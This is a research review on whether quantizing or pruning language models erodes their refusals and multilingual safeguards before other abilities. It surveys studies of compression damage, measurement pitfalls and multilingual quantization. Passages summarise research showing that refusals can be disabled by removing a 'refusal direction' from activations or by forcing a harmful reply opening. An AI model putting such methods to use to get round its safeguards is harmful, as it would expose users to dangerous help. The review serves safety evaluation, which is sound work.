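# Does compression weaken refusals and multilingual safeguards first in language models?

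## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Compression makes a trained model smaller or reduces the computation needed to run it. The two main forms for language models are quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, and pruning, which sets some of them to zero. Either way, the compressed model no longer computes exactly what the original did, and most safety testing happens on the original. One hypothesis is that refusing harmful requests is a rare and weakly learned skill, so compression should damage it before ordinary abilities, and damage it most in languages with little training data.

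Compressed copies are in wide use. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, which a third party can often make with a single command. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, quantized models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Those figures include image and speech models. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, looked for evidence that anyone checks quantized files before release and found no record of even a functional test in the registry pages or file metadata. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, observes that people who do screen compressed copies often measure quality first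 and safety later, if at all.

People who pay for a hosted model can have the same problem. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for comparing chat models, warns that some hosting companies may serve 8-bit or smaller versions without telling the customer. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 hosted endpoints for one open model, gpt-oss-120B, and scored how similar their output was to a 16-bit reference. The six endpoints that ran 8-bit or "Turbo" versions averaged 92.1, while the other thirteen averaged 99.7.

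Below, a "build" is a compressed copy of a model, made by a given method at a given precision. The "full-precision baseline" is the uncompressed model that a build is compared with, usually at 16 bits per weight.

### What quantization and pruning do to the weights

A language model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so 4-bit quantization moves every weight to one of sixteen levels. For example, if six weights run from −0.42 to 0.48, the simplest method spaces sixteen levels evenly across that range, 0.90 / 15 = 0.06 apart, and rounds each weight to the nearest level.

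| Original weight | Level (0 to 15) | Restored value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| −0.17 | 4 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| 0.02 | 7 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.12 | +0.02 |
| 0.31 | 12 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| 0.48 | 15 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

The file stores the level numbers, the step and the starting point. The rounding error is at most half a step, here 0.03. If the largest weight were 2.58 instead of 0.48, the step would grow to 0.20, and the weight of 0.10 would come back as 0.18. A single large weight makes the grid coarser for every weight that shares it, so quantization methods divide the weights into small groups and give each group its own step.

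That bookkeeping adds to the file size. In the format that Kaya uses, each group of 64 weights takes 256 bits, and two 16-bit numbers per group bring the total to 288, or 4.5 bits per weight. The gap between name and size is larger in GGUF, a file format popular for local use, whose labels refer to mixes of several precisions. For Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, the documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists 3.16 bits per weight for Q2_K, 4.00 for Q3_K_M, 4.89 for Q4_K_M and 8.50 for Q8_0. A "3-bit" GGUF file may therefore be nearly as large as a "4-bit" file from another method, so comparing files by label alone can mislead.

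Many methods also use calibration data, a sample of text that they run through the model before rounding. An error in a weight matters in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies, so a method that knows the typical inputs can choose its steps to minimise a weighted error:

Σ hᵢ (wᵢ − ŵᵢ)²

Here wᵢ is the original weight, ŵᵢ the rounded one, and hᵢ a measure of how strongly the sample text drives the input to that weight. The "importance matrix" of llama.cpp works this way. Two other common methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use the sample differently. GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts those still unrounded to cancel the error so far. AWQ rescales the weights that meet the strongest inputs so that rounding harms them less. The choice of text matters here. One of Patodiya's two samples was 100 chunks of 512 tokens (word pieces) from WikiText-2, a collection of English Wikipedia articles.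 Such a sample contains almost no information about which weights a model needs to decline a request in Yoruba.

Pruning sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. At 50% sparsity, half the weights become zero, so the simplest rule would delete the three of the six weights above that are closest to zero (0.02, 0.10 and −0.17). *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) distinguishes this magnitude rule from random deletion and from activation-aware rules. An activation-aware rule also uses sample text, and may keep a small weight that multiplies a large input.

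### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large general collection. It does not reliably refuse anything at that stage. Developers then fine-tune it on pairs of prompts and good replies, and refusals enter as ordinary pairs in which the prompt is harmful and the reply declines. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the quantity to be minimised as

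L(θ) = −E [ Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) ]

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the reply, and π_θ is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to that token. The average runs over general and safety examples together. Nothing in the formula marks a refusal as special, so its influence depends on how many refusals the data contain. Developers usually follow this with preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse replies, and often with reinforcement learning, which scores replies that the model generates itself.

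*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open family of models, lists every dataset used to train the chat version, and safety data is a small share of the total. The three safety sets supply 110,295 of 2,152,112 fine-tuning prompts (5.1%) and 26,671 of 259,922 preference prompts (10.3%). These sets also include harmless prompts, so the share of refusals is lower. The final reinforcement learning stage used general chat, mathematics and code.

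Safety data is also mostly in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, give practical reasons for this. Native speakers are expensive to recruit for such sensitive work, and machine translation misses locally specific harms. Language models that could generate or translate the material often refuse to, because the prompts are harmful by design.

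A third kind of thinness is that safety training can mainly affect the start of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with the untuned models they were built from and found that they differed mainly in the probabilities of a reply's first few tokens. On 330 harmful instructions, the chat model Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The untuned Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers forced its reply to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, as the researchers forced the chat models to start with more tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

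Qi and colleagues call this shallow alignment and attribute it to training. People who write example replies do not naturally begin with harmful help and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the bad openings that reinforcement learning could penalise. Shallowness comes from common training methods and can change with them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting the training examples in a staged order roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe tokens, with much of the gain deep in the reply.

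### The refusal direction

Inside the model, each token has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that every layer updates. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. They did this at each layer and at several token positions, then kept the difference vector r that controlled refusal best. With r̂ as the same vector scaled to length one, they made two interventions on an activation x:

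removal: x′ = x − r̂ (r̂ᵀx)

addition: x′ = x + r

Removal deletes the part of the activation along r̂. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights, removal largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and addition made them refuse harmless ones, such as one for the health benefits of yoga.

Later work suggests that refusal is more complicated than a single switch. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports geometrically distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, although steering along any of them had much the same effect. *Minionese* (2026) summarises evidence that many directions can control refusal, and that recognising harm and refusing are separable inside the model. If so, a compressed model could still recognise that a request is harmful but answer it anyway.

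It is unclear whether any of this makes refusal fragile. If refusal depends on a few opening tokens and a narrow part of the activations, a small error at the first token can change the whole reply. But a random error may have little effect on a single strong direction, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions it typically has only about one sixty-fourth of its length along any given direction. Rounding error may not behave like random error, though. The training figures are also ambiguous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites evidence that a 5% share of refusal examples in training is often enough to produce safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. This could mean that refusal is superficial, but it could equally mean that refusal is simple, in which case rounding might do it little damage.

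### Four claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis borrows from earlier findings that compression costs neural networks most on rare examples, a line of work that *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) traces from pruned image classifiers to low-resource languages, meaning languages with little text in the training data. Applied to refusals, it bundles together four claims:

1. **Order.** As compression gets stronger, refusals start to fall before general ability does.
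2. **Selectivity.** Within a single build, refusals fall more than other behaviours, such as answering truthfully or following instructions.
3. **Language.** Refusals fall more in low-resource languages than in English.
4. **Cause.** Refusals fall because they were rare in training.

One of these claims can hold when another fails. If a build loses both its refusals and its arithmetic in Swahili but keeps both in English, the language claim holds for that build but the selectivity claim does not. A build might also lose refusals selectively for a reason unrelated to rarity, such as the calibration text.

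### Three measures of disproportionate loss

The first three claims all say that one loss is larger than another, which requires a unit. Let p₀ be the refusal rate of the full-precision baseline and p₁ that of the build. There are three natural candidates:

- percentage points lost: p₀ − p₁
- share of the baseline lost: (p₀ − p₁) / p₀
- fall in log-odds: ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] − ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)]

The odds are the number of refusals per non-refusal, and the last measure is the factor by which that ratio shrinks. In an invented example, compression might lower the refusal rate from 95% to 85% in English and from 50% to 40% in Swahili.

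| Measure of loss | English (95% to 85%) | Swahili (50% to 40%) | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 10 | Equal |
| Share of baseline | 10.5% | 20% | Swahili |
| Log-odds | 1.21 | 0.41 | English |

The same four rates support three different conclusions under different measures. Comparing shares of baseline can also give a different result depending on whether one counts refusals or harmful answers. If every request that is not refused gets a harmful answer, harmful answers have tripled in English, from 5% to 15%, and risen by a fifth in Swahili, from 50% to 60%, so English now looks worse hit. Comparisons in percentage points or log-odds do not depend on that choice.

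Psychologists who study forgetting have met this difficulty. *Discourse on measurement* shows that equal losses of memory strength can appear as unequal drops in recall rate, so a claim about which material fades faster depends on how recall is assumed to relate to memory strength. *Refining Bayesian hierarchical MPT modeling* notes that a move from 0.85 to 0.95 is a larger change than a move from 0.55 to 0.65 on a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 1.

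The problem is acute here because safeguards in low-resource languages are often weak before any compression. A language that starts at a 20% refusal rate can lose at most 20 points, while English can lose 95. Log-odds avoid that limit but are unstable near the ceiling. In a test of 100 prompts, losing just two refusals, from 99 to 97, lowers the log-odds by 1.12, almost as much as the English drop in the table. Results carry the most weight when the two languages start from the same rate, or when one rate falls while the other holds or rises, because all three measures then agree on which language lost more.

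### Subtracting English, then competence

The language claim calls for a comparison of changes. Economists call the standard calculation difference-in-differences. For language L it is

D(L) = (change in language L) − (change in English)

where each change is the build's rate minus the baseline's. A negative D(L) means that language L lost more. If refusals fall by 20 points in Swahili and by 8 in English, D is −12. Subtracting in this way removes the gap that existed before compression, which a comparison of compressed builds alone would wrongly count as damage.

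In economics, the comparison group is usually untreated, such as states that did not raise their minimum wage. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) sets out the assumption this requires, that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. Compression affects English too, so D(L) measures extra loss relative to English, not the whole effect of compression. The assumption here is therefore that both languages would lose equally on the chosen scale if language made no difference. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) includes the warning that an assumption of this type, if true of raw levels, will generally fail for their logarithms. Similarly, in the invented example, D(Swahili) is zero in percentage points but +0.80 in log-odds, an extra loss in English.

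An extra loss of refusals in Swahili might still reflect nothing more than worse Swahili. A capability control, meaning a test of general ability in the same language, allows a further subtraction:

T(L) = D(L) for refusals − D(L) for ability

If accuracy on a test of general knowledge falls by 13 points in Swahili and 4 in English, D for ability is −9, and subtracting it leaves only 3 of the 12 extra points of lost refusal. The subtraction is crude because it treats a point of accuracy as equal to a point of refusal. On a test with four options, guessing alone earns 25%, so a fall from 40% to 35% removes a third of the model's accuracy above chance. A study should therefore report both values of D alongside the remainder.

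Sample size limits how precisely D can be estimated. With 100 independent prompts for each rate in the table above, the 95% interval for D extends about 16 percentage points on either side. Testing both builds on the same prompts usually narrows the interval, but subtracting a capability control widens it again.

### What would count against each claim

The claim that compression weakens refusals first is wrong if general ability declines at a compression level where refusals still hold, or if both start to decline at the same level. Testing it requires several versions of one model, from mildly to severely compressed, because a single badly damaged version can't show which declined first. The tests of refusals and general ability must also be about equally sensitive. A benchmark with thousands of questions will detect a small decline that a set of 100 harmful prompts would miss, so general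 ability may appear to decline first only because its test is more sensitive.

A build would be evidence against selectivity if its truthfulness or instruction-following dropped as much as its refusal rate, or if its refusal rate rose. The refusal rate has to be reported with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, because a build that produces gibberish refuses less without becoming more harmful. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, also matters. If it falls about as much as refusal of harmful requests, the build has become more compliant in general, not just with harmful requests.

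A D(L) near or above zero would contradict the language claim if its interval were narrow enough to rule out a meaningful loss. If D(L) is clearly negative but the capability control accounts for nearly all of it, refusals did fall more in that language, but so did the model's general capability.

The proposed cause, rarity in training, is the hardest part of the claim to test, because languages with little training data tend also to be missing from calibration text and safety datasets. A direct experiment would train copies of one model with different numbers of refusal examples, compress them identically and compare how much each copy's refusals weaken. If the copies with more examples lost just as much, rarity would be a poor explanation. An easier check is to compare refusal with other rare skills. The fine-tuning mix of *Olmo 3* includes 5,000 prompts from a dataset about tables, less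 than a twentieth of the number of safety prompts. If rarity drives the damage, skill with tables should suffer more than refusal, unless the model had already learned that skill in pre-training. Another test would change only the calibration text. Any loss that varies with the text cannot be due to rarity in training alone, since the training has stayed the same.

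## Pruned image classifiers and the examples they lose

The idea that compression makes a network less accurate on rare examples comes from image classification. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, tested whether a small fall in average accuracy can hide large falls on a few kinds of image. They used ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes; CIFAR-10, which has ten; and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task was to recognise blond hair.

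The researchers pruned the networks gradually during training, removing the weights with the smallest magnitudes until 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were gone. A deleted weight could return if later training steps made it large again. They also quantized finished networks from 32 bits to 16 or 8, with no further training. One of the two 8-bit formats, called fixed-point, was calibrated on 100 training images.

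### Thirty networks at each level

Two networks that start training from different random weights will disagree about some images even without compression. Hooker and colleagues therefore trained 30 networks for each level of pruning and compared the groups. For every class they took the recall, which is the share of that class's images that a network labels correctly, and subtracted the network's overall accuracy:

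dₖ = (recall on the class in network k) − (overall accuracy of network k)

They compared the 30 values from the compressed networks with the 30 from the uncompressed ones using Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages that does not assume equal spread. A class counted as significantly affected if the p-value was 0.05 or lower. Because the subtraction removes the overall change, a class can count as affected only if it lost more or less accuracy than the network as a whole. This tests selectivity, as defined above, in percentage points.

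They also compared the networks' labels for each image. An image is a Pruning Identified Exemplar, or PIE, if the label that the compressed networks gave most often differs from the one that the uncompressed networks gave most often. This definition doesn't use the true label, so some PIEs are images that the compressed networks get right and the uncompressed ones get wrong.

| ImageNet networks | Accuracy | Classes significantly affected (of 1,000) | PIEs |
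|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

At 50% sparsity the networks lost less than one point of accuracy overall, yet accuracy on 170 classes changed significantly. Some of these classes gained relative to the average, but the average fall was much larger than the average rise, so the losses were more concentrated than the gains. On CIFAR-10, one class of ten changed significantly at 30% sparsity, one at 50%, none at 70% and two at 90%. Hooker and colleagues suspect that so few changed because the network had more weights than the smaller task needed.

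With 1,000 classes and a threshold of 0.05, about 50 classes would be counted in the table by chance even if compression did nothing. The counts for 16-bit storage and 30% pruning are barely above that, and the fixed-point count of 119 is modestly higher. Chance also adds to the PIE counts. Storing weights in 16 bits hardly alters them, but it still produced 2,019 PIEs, more than 30% pruning did. Most of these are probably images on which the vote was already close. If 16 of 30 networks label an image "canoe" and 14 label it "paddle", another 30 uncompressed networks could easily split the other way. The effects of heavy pruning are far too large to be due to chance, but the evidence that 8-bit quantization affects some classes more than others is much weaker.

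### Hard images and rare images

Hooker and colleagues had 85 people examine 1,230 ImageNet images to find out what PIEs have in common. About half of the images were PIEs, and the participants were not told which.

| What people saw in the image | Other images | PIEs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or inadequate label | 8.90% | 20.05% |
| Several objects | 39.53% | 59.15% |
| Needs a fine distinction between similar classes | 8.9% | 43.55% |
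| Corruption such as blur or overlaid text | 14.37% | 13.72% |
| Abstract depiction, such as a cartoon | 3.43% | 5.76% |

Hooker and colleagues concluded that compression impairs accuracy on the "long-tail of less frequent instances". The human study doesn't establish this, because none of the five attributes in the table measures how often similar images appear in the training data. Abstract depictions come closest to being rare, but they make up under 6% of the PIEs. The large differences are in labels, crowded scenes and fine distinctions, all of which make an image hard to classify however common it is. ImageNet's classes are also of roughly equal size, so rarity can't explain the loss of a whole class there.

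Even the uncompressed networks were less accurate on these images. Their accuracy was 76.75% on the full test set, 39.81% on the PIEs from 90% pruning, and 26.21% on the PIEs from 30% pruning. Light pruning therefore changed answers mainly on images that the uncompressed networks already misclassified.

Rare and mislabelled examples are hard to tell apart by the probabilities a network gives them. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) built training sets from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 20% of the images were atypical, another 20% had shuffled labels and 60% were typical. In one version, the atypical images appeared once and the typical images twice. By the end of ordinary training, the networks gave atypical and mislabelled images the same range of low probabilities. When the researchers added flipped and cropped copies during training, the networks grew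 more confident on the atypical images, while probabilities for the mislabelled ones mostly stayed low. More data helps with rare examples but not with wrong labels. A low probability or a changed answer after pruning therefore does not show whether an image is rare or mislabelled.

Tests on images unlike any in the training set give better support for the long-tail reading. Hooker and colleagues tested the ImageNet networks on photographs with artificial noise, blur and fog. Pruning to 90% sparsity reduced accuracy under impulse noise, which adds random bright and dark pixels, from 42.23% to 25.29%. This 17-point loss, compared with 4 points on clean images, is also larger as a share of the baseline and in log-odds. But the loss varied greatly with the type of corruption, and was only 5 points for changes in brightness.

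### Blond men in CelebA

CelebA allows a more direct test because its labels show how common each group is. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training set, and blond women (strictly, people labelled "not male") about 14%. In a follow-up paper, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) pruned networks trained to recognise blond hair and broke down the errors by sex and age. At 95% sparsity, overall accuracy fell from 94.73% to 93.39%. The rates below are averages over ten networks.

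| Error | Uncompressed | 95% pruned | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond men labelled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 0.46 |
| Non-blond women labelled blond | 4.12% | 4.39% | 0.27 |
| Blond men missed | 62.65% | 67.92% | 5.27 |
| Blond women missed | 19.09% | 26.78% | 7.69 |

In the headline result, shown in the first two rows, false positives rose by about 50% for men and 6% for women, relative to their starting values. Hooker and colleagues tie this to the scarcity of blond men, but a false positive for a man is an error on a man who is not blond, and such men are common in the dataset. The rare group, blond men, is in the third row, and whether they lost more recall than blond women depends on the measure. They lost fewer percentage points and less in log-odds (0.23 against 0.44), but a larger share of their starting recall (14% against 9.5%). The uncompressed networks already missed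 nearly two-thirds of blond men, so this is a real case of the problem in the invented Swahili example above.

The same paper reports that under-represented attributes appear among the changed images more often than their share of the training data would predict. This is consistent with a rarity effect, but a network trained on few examples of an attribute is also likely to make uncertain predictions about it, so the effects of rarity and uncertainty are again hard to separate.

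In a later study of the same photographs, *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) found less harm from pruning. They ranked weights across the whole network instead of layer by layer and trained for longer. At 90–95% sparsity, their networks were as accurate as the originals and showed no significant increase in bias, though bias grew at higher sparsity. They also found a closer link to uncertainty, as the images whose labels changed were largely those that the unpruned network had classified with low confidence.

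One of their measurements does fit the rarity account. Networks trained on all 40 CelebA attributes at once gave the less common answer at only 90% of its true frequency, and this fell to 81% at 99.5% sparsity. Extreme pruning therefore pushed answers further towards the more common one. Iofinova and colleagues reversed some of the harm without retraining. Resetting the cut-off for a "yes" on each attribute greatly reduced how much the networks exaggerated links between attributes and groups such as men. Part of the harm therefore came from shifted cut-offs rather than a lost ability to tell the images apart.

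The pruning method can also cause damage that looks like forgetting. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) pruned small networks that sort internet traffic into 34 classes. Removing 80% of the weights from every layer halved the average score per class and materially damaged 17 classes. The first layer had only 192 weights, and leaving them unpruned prevented nearly all of the loss. A class-level collapse in one pruned network may therefore reflect the pruning method more than the rarity of the classes.

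### Rare diseases in medical images

The clearest evidence that frequency matters comes from medical datasets, where some labels are hundreds of times more common than others. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) used chest X-rays with 20 labels and skin photographs with eight. In the X-ray training set, 44,625 images are labelled "no finding" and 88 are labelled pneumomediastinum (air in the centre of the chest). They pruned two kinds of network by four methods, in steps of 5% up to 95% sparsity, with three training runs each. For each label, they recorded the sparsity at which average precision first fell by 20% of its starting value. Average precision measures how well the network ranks images with the label above those without it.

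Rarer classes generally reached that point at lower sparsity and had lost more by 95%. This trend appeared with all four methods, including random deletion, although some classes did not follow it. Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network learns many overlapping features for a common disease and few for a rare one, so pruning across the whole network is more likely to remove weights that the rare one depends on. They did not test this hypothesis, nor did they test quantization.

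Their measure probably exaggerates the trend. A network that ranks images at random has an average precision roughly equal to the share of images with the label. That is 0.38 for "no finding", which covers 8,015 of the 21,081 test X-rays, and below 0.003 for the rarest test label, calcified aorta, which covers 55. If pruning left the network ranking both at random, its score would fall by nearly 100% on the rare label and by much less on the common one. Scores based on 55 images also fluctuate more, so they may cross a 20% threshold early by chance. Because the trend is consistent across methods, this is still the best evidence for an effect of rarity among the image studies, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

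Rare conditions may also be harder to see. In *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to judge chest X-rays on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed. The radiologists found that these X-rays had more label errors, poorer image quality and more difficult diagnoses, much as the volunteers had found with ImageNet.

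Pruned text classifiers show a different pattern by class. Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, repeated the 30-network comparison on two kinds of text classifier, using eight pruning methods and four datasets. On the two datasets that sort documents by topic, the difficulty of a text predicted the damage better than the frequency of its class did. PIEs occurred in classes of every size, roughly in proportion to the number of texts, except in the most frequent classes. They tended to be longer texts with more difficult words.

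### Which texts suffer when language models lose bits

All of these networks are classifiers, and nearly all of the damage came from pruning. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, studied the case closer to a compressed chat model. They quantized four language models with 7 to 70 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits by several methods, including GPTQ and AWQ, and ran them on 10,000 English web texts. For each text x they measured

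e(x) = NLL(x; quantized) − NLL(x; full precision)

where NLL is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each token. It is higher when the text surprises the model more, so e(x) is the extra surprise that quantization causes.

Different quantization methods tended to fail on the same texts. Across 50 pairs of quantized models, each pair made from the same original, the correlation between errors averaged 0.82. The worst-hit tenth of texts also overlapped far more than expected by chance. Which texts are damaged most therefore depends largely on the text and the original model rather than the quantization method. This supports one half of the long-tail idea, that compression concentrates its harm on particular inputs.

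The results gave less support to the other half, that those inputs are the rare ones. Chang and colleagues treated a text as long-tail if the full-precision Llama3-70B predicted it very poorly, with an NLL of 4 or more. In the 3-bit AWQ version, the error on these texts averaged 0.14, which lowers the typical probability of a token by about 13%. On texts that the original predicted very well, with an NLL of 1 or less, the errors that stood out averaged 0.67, which roughly halves that probability. In the 3-bit GPTQ version, the corresponding averages were 0.30 and 1.00. They also tested Mistral-12B at 3 bits on factual questions, where accuracy dropped most for subjects of middling popularity and least for the most obscure and the most famous.

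The long-tail account predicts larger losses on rare material, but the losses there were smaller on both tests. The study therefore weakens the case for rarity as a general explanation of quantization damage, at least for English text at 3 and 4 bits. Neither result proves that rarity protects a text, because the model may have had little skill to lose. A model may predict a text poorly because the text is garbled, and a model that already fails most questions about obscure subjects has little accuracy left to lose.

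Chang and colleagues offer a different cause. Each layer of a language model adds its result to a running activation, then rescales that activation before the next step. Texts with large errors had unusually small running activations in the later layers. Rescaling turned these into unusually large inputs, which multiplied the rounding errors in the weights. In the 3-bit models, the average correlation between the size of the final activation and the error ranged from −0.66 to −0.80, depending on the model. The texts with the largest errors covered all 24 topics in a standard classification, and the researchers noticed nothing unusual about them.

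### From image classes to refusals

The image results carry over only if refusals are rare in the training data, as rare diseases are. Pneumomediastinum, for example, appears in about 0.1% of the X-ray training images. About one in twenty of the prompts used to fine-tune *Olmo 3* were safety prompts, and many of the replies to them begin in much the same way. Refusal as a whole therefore seems closer to a class of medium frequency than to a rare one. If any examples are comparably rare, they are more likely to be requests involving unusual kinds of harm, or ordinary harmful requests in a language that the safety data barely covers.

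Quantization would also have to act like heavy pruning. In the 2019 experiments, 8-bit networks showed only a fraction of the damage seen at 90% sparsity. The pruned networks also kept training as they lost weights, so they had a chance to protect common classes and sacrifice rare ones. Most 4-bit chat models get no such training. Retraining isn't strictly necessary for the effect, since two of the methods Khalid and colleagues used involved none and still harmed rare classes more. But of these studies, only Chang and colleagues' went as low as 4 bits, and its results point the other way.

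Finally, the damage must be large enough to change the reply. An image gets a new label only when another label becomes more probable than the old one, which happens most easily when the two were close. Likewise, a language model stops refusing a request only when a compliant opening becomes more probable than "I cannot". A model that refuses a plainly harmful request with near certainty can therefore tolerate a lot of error, but its responses to borderline requests can change more easily, in either direction. The pattern of changes can distinguish difficulty from rarity as the explanation. If difficulty matters, compression should turn some refusals into answers and some answers into refusals, mostly among borderline requests, whereas if rarity matters, most changes should be from refusing to answering, since answering is more common. A language in which the model already refuses unreliably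 will have more borderline requests, and could lose more refusals for that reason alone.

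## Quantized multilingual models and their loss of ability by language

Comparing languages can test whether rarity in the training data explains the damage from compression, because a multilingual model learns from far more text in English than in Yoruba. Most studies of compressed multilingual models measure general ability and include no harmful requests, so they can serve as the capability control for the claim about multilingual safeguards.

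### Early results from pruning

People who speak languages with little training text often live where computing power and mobile data are expensive, so they depend most on compressed models. Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021) named this problem in *The Low-Resource Double Bind* and tested how compression affects translation from English into Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and German. They trained a separate model for each language on text from Jehovah's Witnesses magazines and pruned it during training. With up to 80% of its weights removed, every model kept at least 95% of its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation. From 90%, scores fell sharply, and more on randomly chosen sentences than on the most frequent ones.

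When each model had only 200,000 training sentences, pruning to 90% sparsity also improved translation of text from other sources, such as software documentation. Ahia and colleagues attribute this to reduced memorisation. On unusual German sentences from the training set, pruning cut the BLEU score from 62.0 to 24.9, but on unusual sentences the model had never seen, the score rose slightly, from 22.4 to 23.1.

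Ogueji, Ahia and colleagues (2022), in *Intriguing Properties of Compression on Multilingual Models*, found a similar reversal in mBERT, an early multilingual model from Google. They pruned it while training it to find the names of people, places and organisations in 40 languages. At 50–70% sparsity, performance improved slightly in 26 of the 40 languages, including Yoruba, Burmese and Javanese, which had only 100 training sentences each. At higher sparsity, performance fell most in the languages with the least data. Both studies, like the 2019 image experiments, kept training the models while removing weights.

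### Four chat models in up to 23 languages

*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of quantized chat models across languages. It covered four models from Cohere: Command R+ (103 billion parameters), Command R (35 billion), and two versions of Aya 23 (35 and 8 billion). The Command models were tested in ten languages and the Aya models in up to 23. The tests included general knowledge, school mathematics, translation and, for Aya, reading comprehension.

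At 8 bits, the average score changed by 0.3% or less in the Aya builds and in the Command builds that had only their weights quantized. Losses were larger at 4 bits, and the table lists them for languages other than English. All figures are relative to the full-precision score. The "ungrouped" build used one rounding step for a whole column of weights instead of one for each small group.

| 4-bit build | All tests | General knowledge | Mathematics |
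|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ 103B, grouped | −0.9% | −1.4% | −2.9% |
| Command R+ 103B, ungrouped | −2.5% | −4.3% | −8.8% |
| Command R 35B, grouped | −2.8% | −2.0% | −13.1% |
| Aya 23 35B | −2.9% | −2.7% | −6.0% |
| Aya 23 8B | −3.7% | −3.2% | −7.5% |

Quantization reduced mathematical ability more than general knowledge in every build. Smaller models generally lost more than larger ones, and the rounding method affected the loss about as much as model size did.

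Languages in non-Latin scripts lost more on average, but the gap was small. In the ungrouped build of Command R+, average scores on tests other than mathematics fell by 0.7% in five European languages and by 1.9% across Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Korean lost the most (2.9%), then Chinese (2.3%). In the grouped build, the average losses were 0.4% and 0.7%, respectively.

Whether English lost less than the other languages depended on the model. On the tests that Marchisio and colleagues could run in English, the grouped build of Command R+ lost 2.0% in English and 1.5% in the other languages. For Command R, the losses were 1.2% and 5.2%, and nearly all of that gap came from mathematics. Its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 58.5% to 57.2% in English, but from 56.6% to 47.2% in German and from 44.4% to 36.7% in Chinese. German started almost level with English, so it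 lost more on any of the measures set out earlier, even though it uses the Latin script, is closely related to English and has plenty of training text.

### What human raters noticed

Marchisio and colleagues also asked native speakers to compare replies from the grouped 4-bit build of Command R+ with the original's. The raters saw each pair in random order. One set of 150 prompts was demanding, and another was easier.

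| Prompts | French | Spanish | Japanese | Korean | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | −16.6% | −4.6% | −16.0% | −4.6% | −7.4% |
| Easier | −9.4% | −1.4% | +2.6% | −8.0% | −10.0% |

The paper's best-known claim is that automatic tests severely underestimate the damage, since the Japanese scores fell by 1.7% on those tests and by 16.0% in the human ratings. But these percentages measure different things. The human figure is a rescaled win rate:

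(w − 50) / 50

where w is the percentage of comparisons that the quantized model won. A figure of −16.0% means that it won 42% of them, when two equally good models would each win 50%. Replies that are all very slightly worse could lose most comparisons, so a 16% loss here does not mean that the replies were 16% worse.

With 150 prompts, the 95% interval for a win rate is about ±8 points, or ±16% on the rescaled figure. The French and Japanese losses are about as large as chance could plausibly produce, and the differences between languages could easily be due to chance. The average loss of 10.5% across the four non-English languages on demanding prompts is less likely to be a chance result. People did notice the quantization, but their ratings don't show that it harmed other languages more than English, which had the largest loss of the five on the easier prompts.

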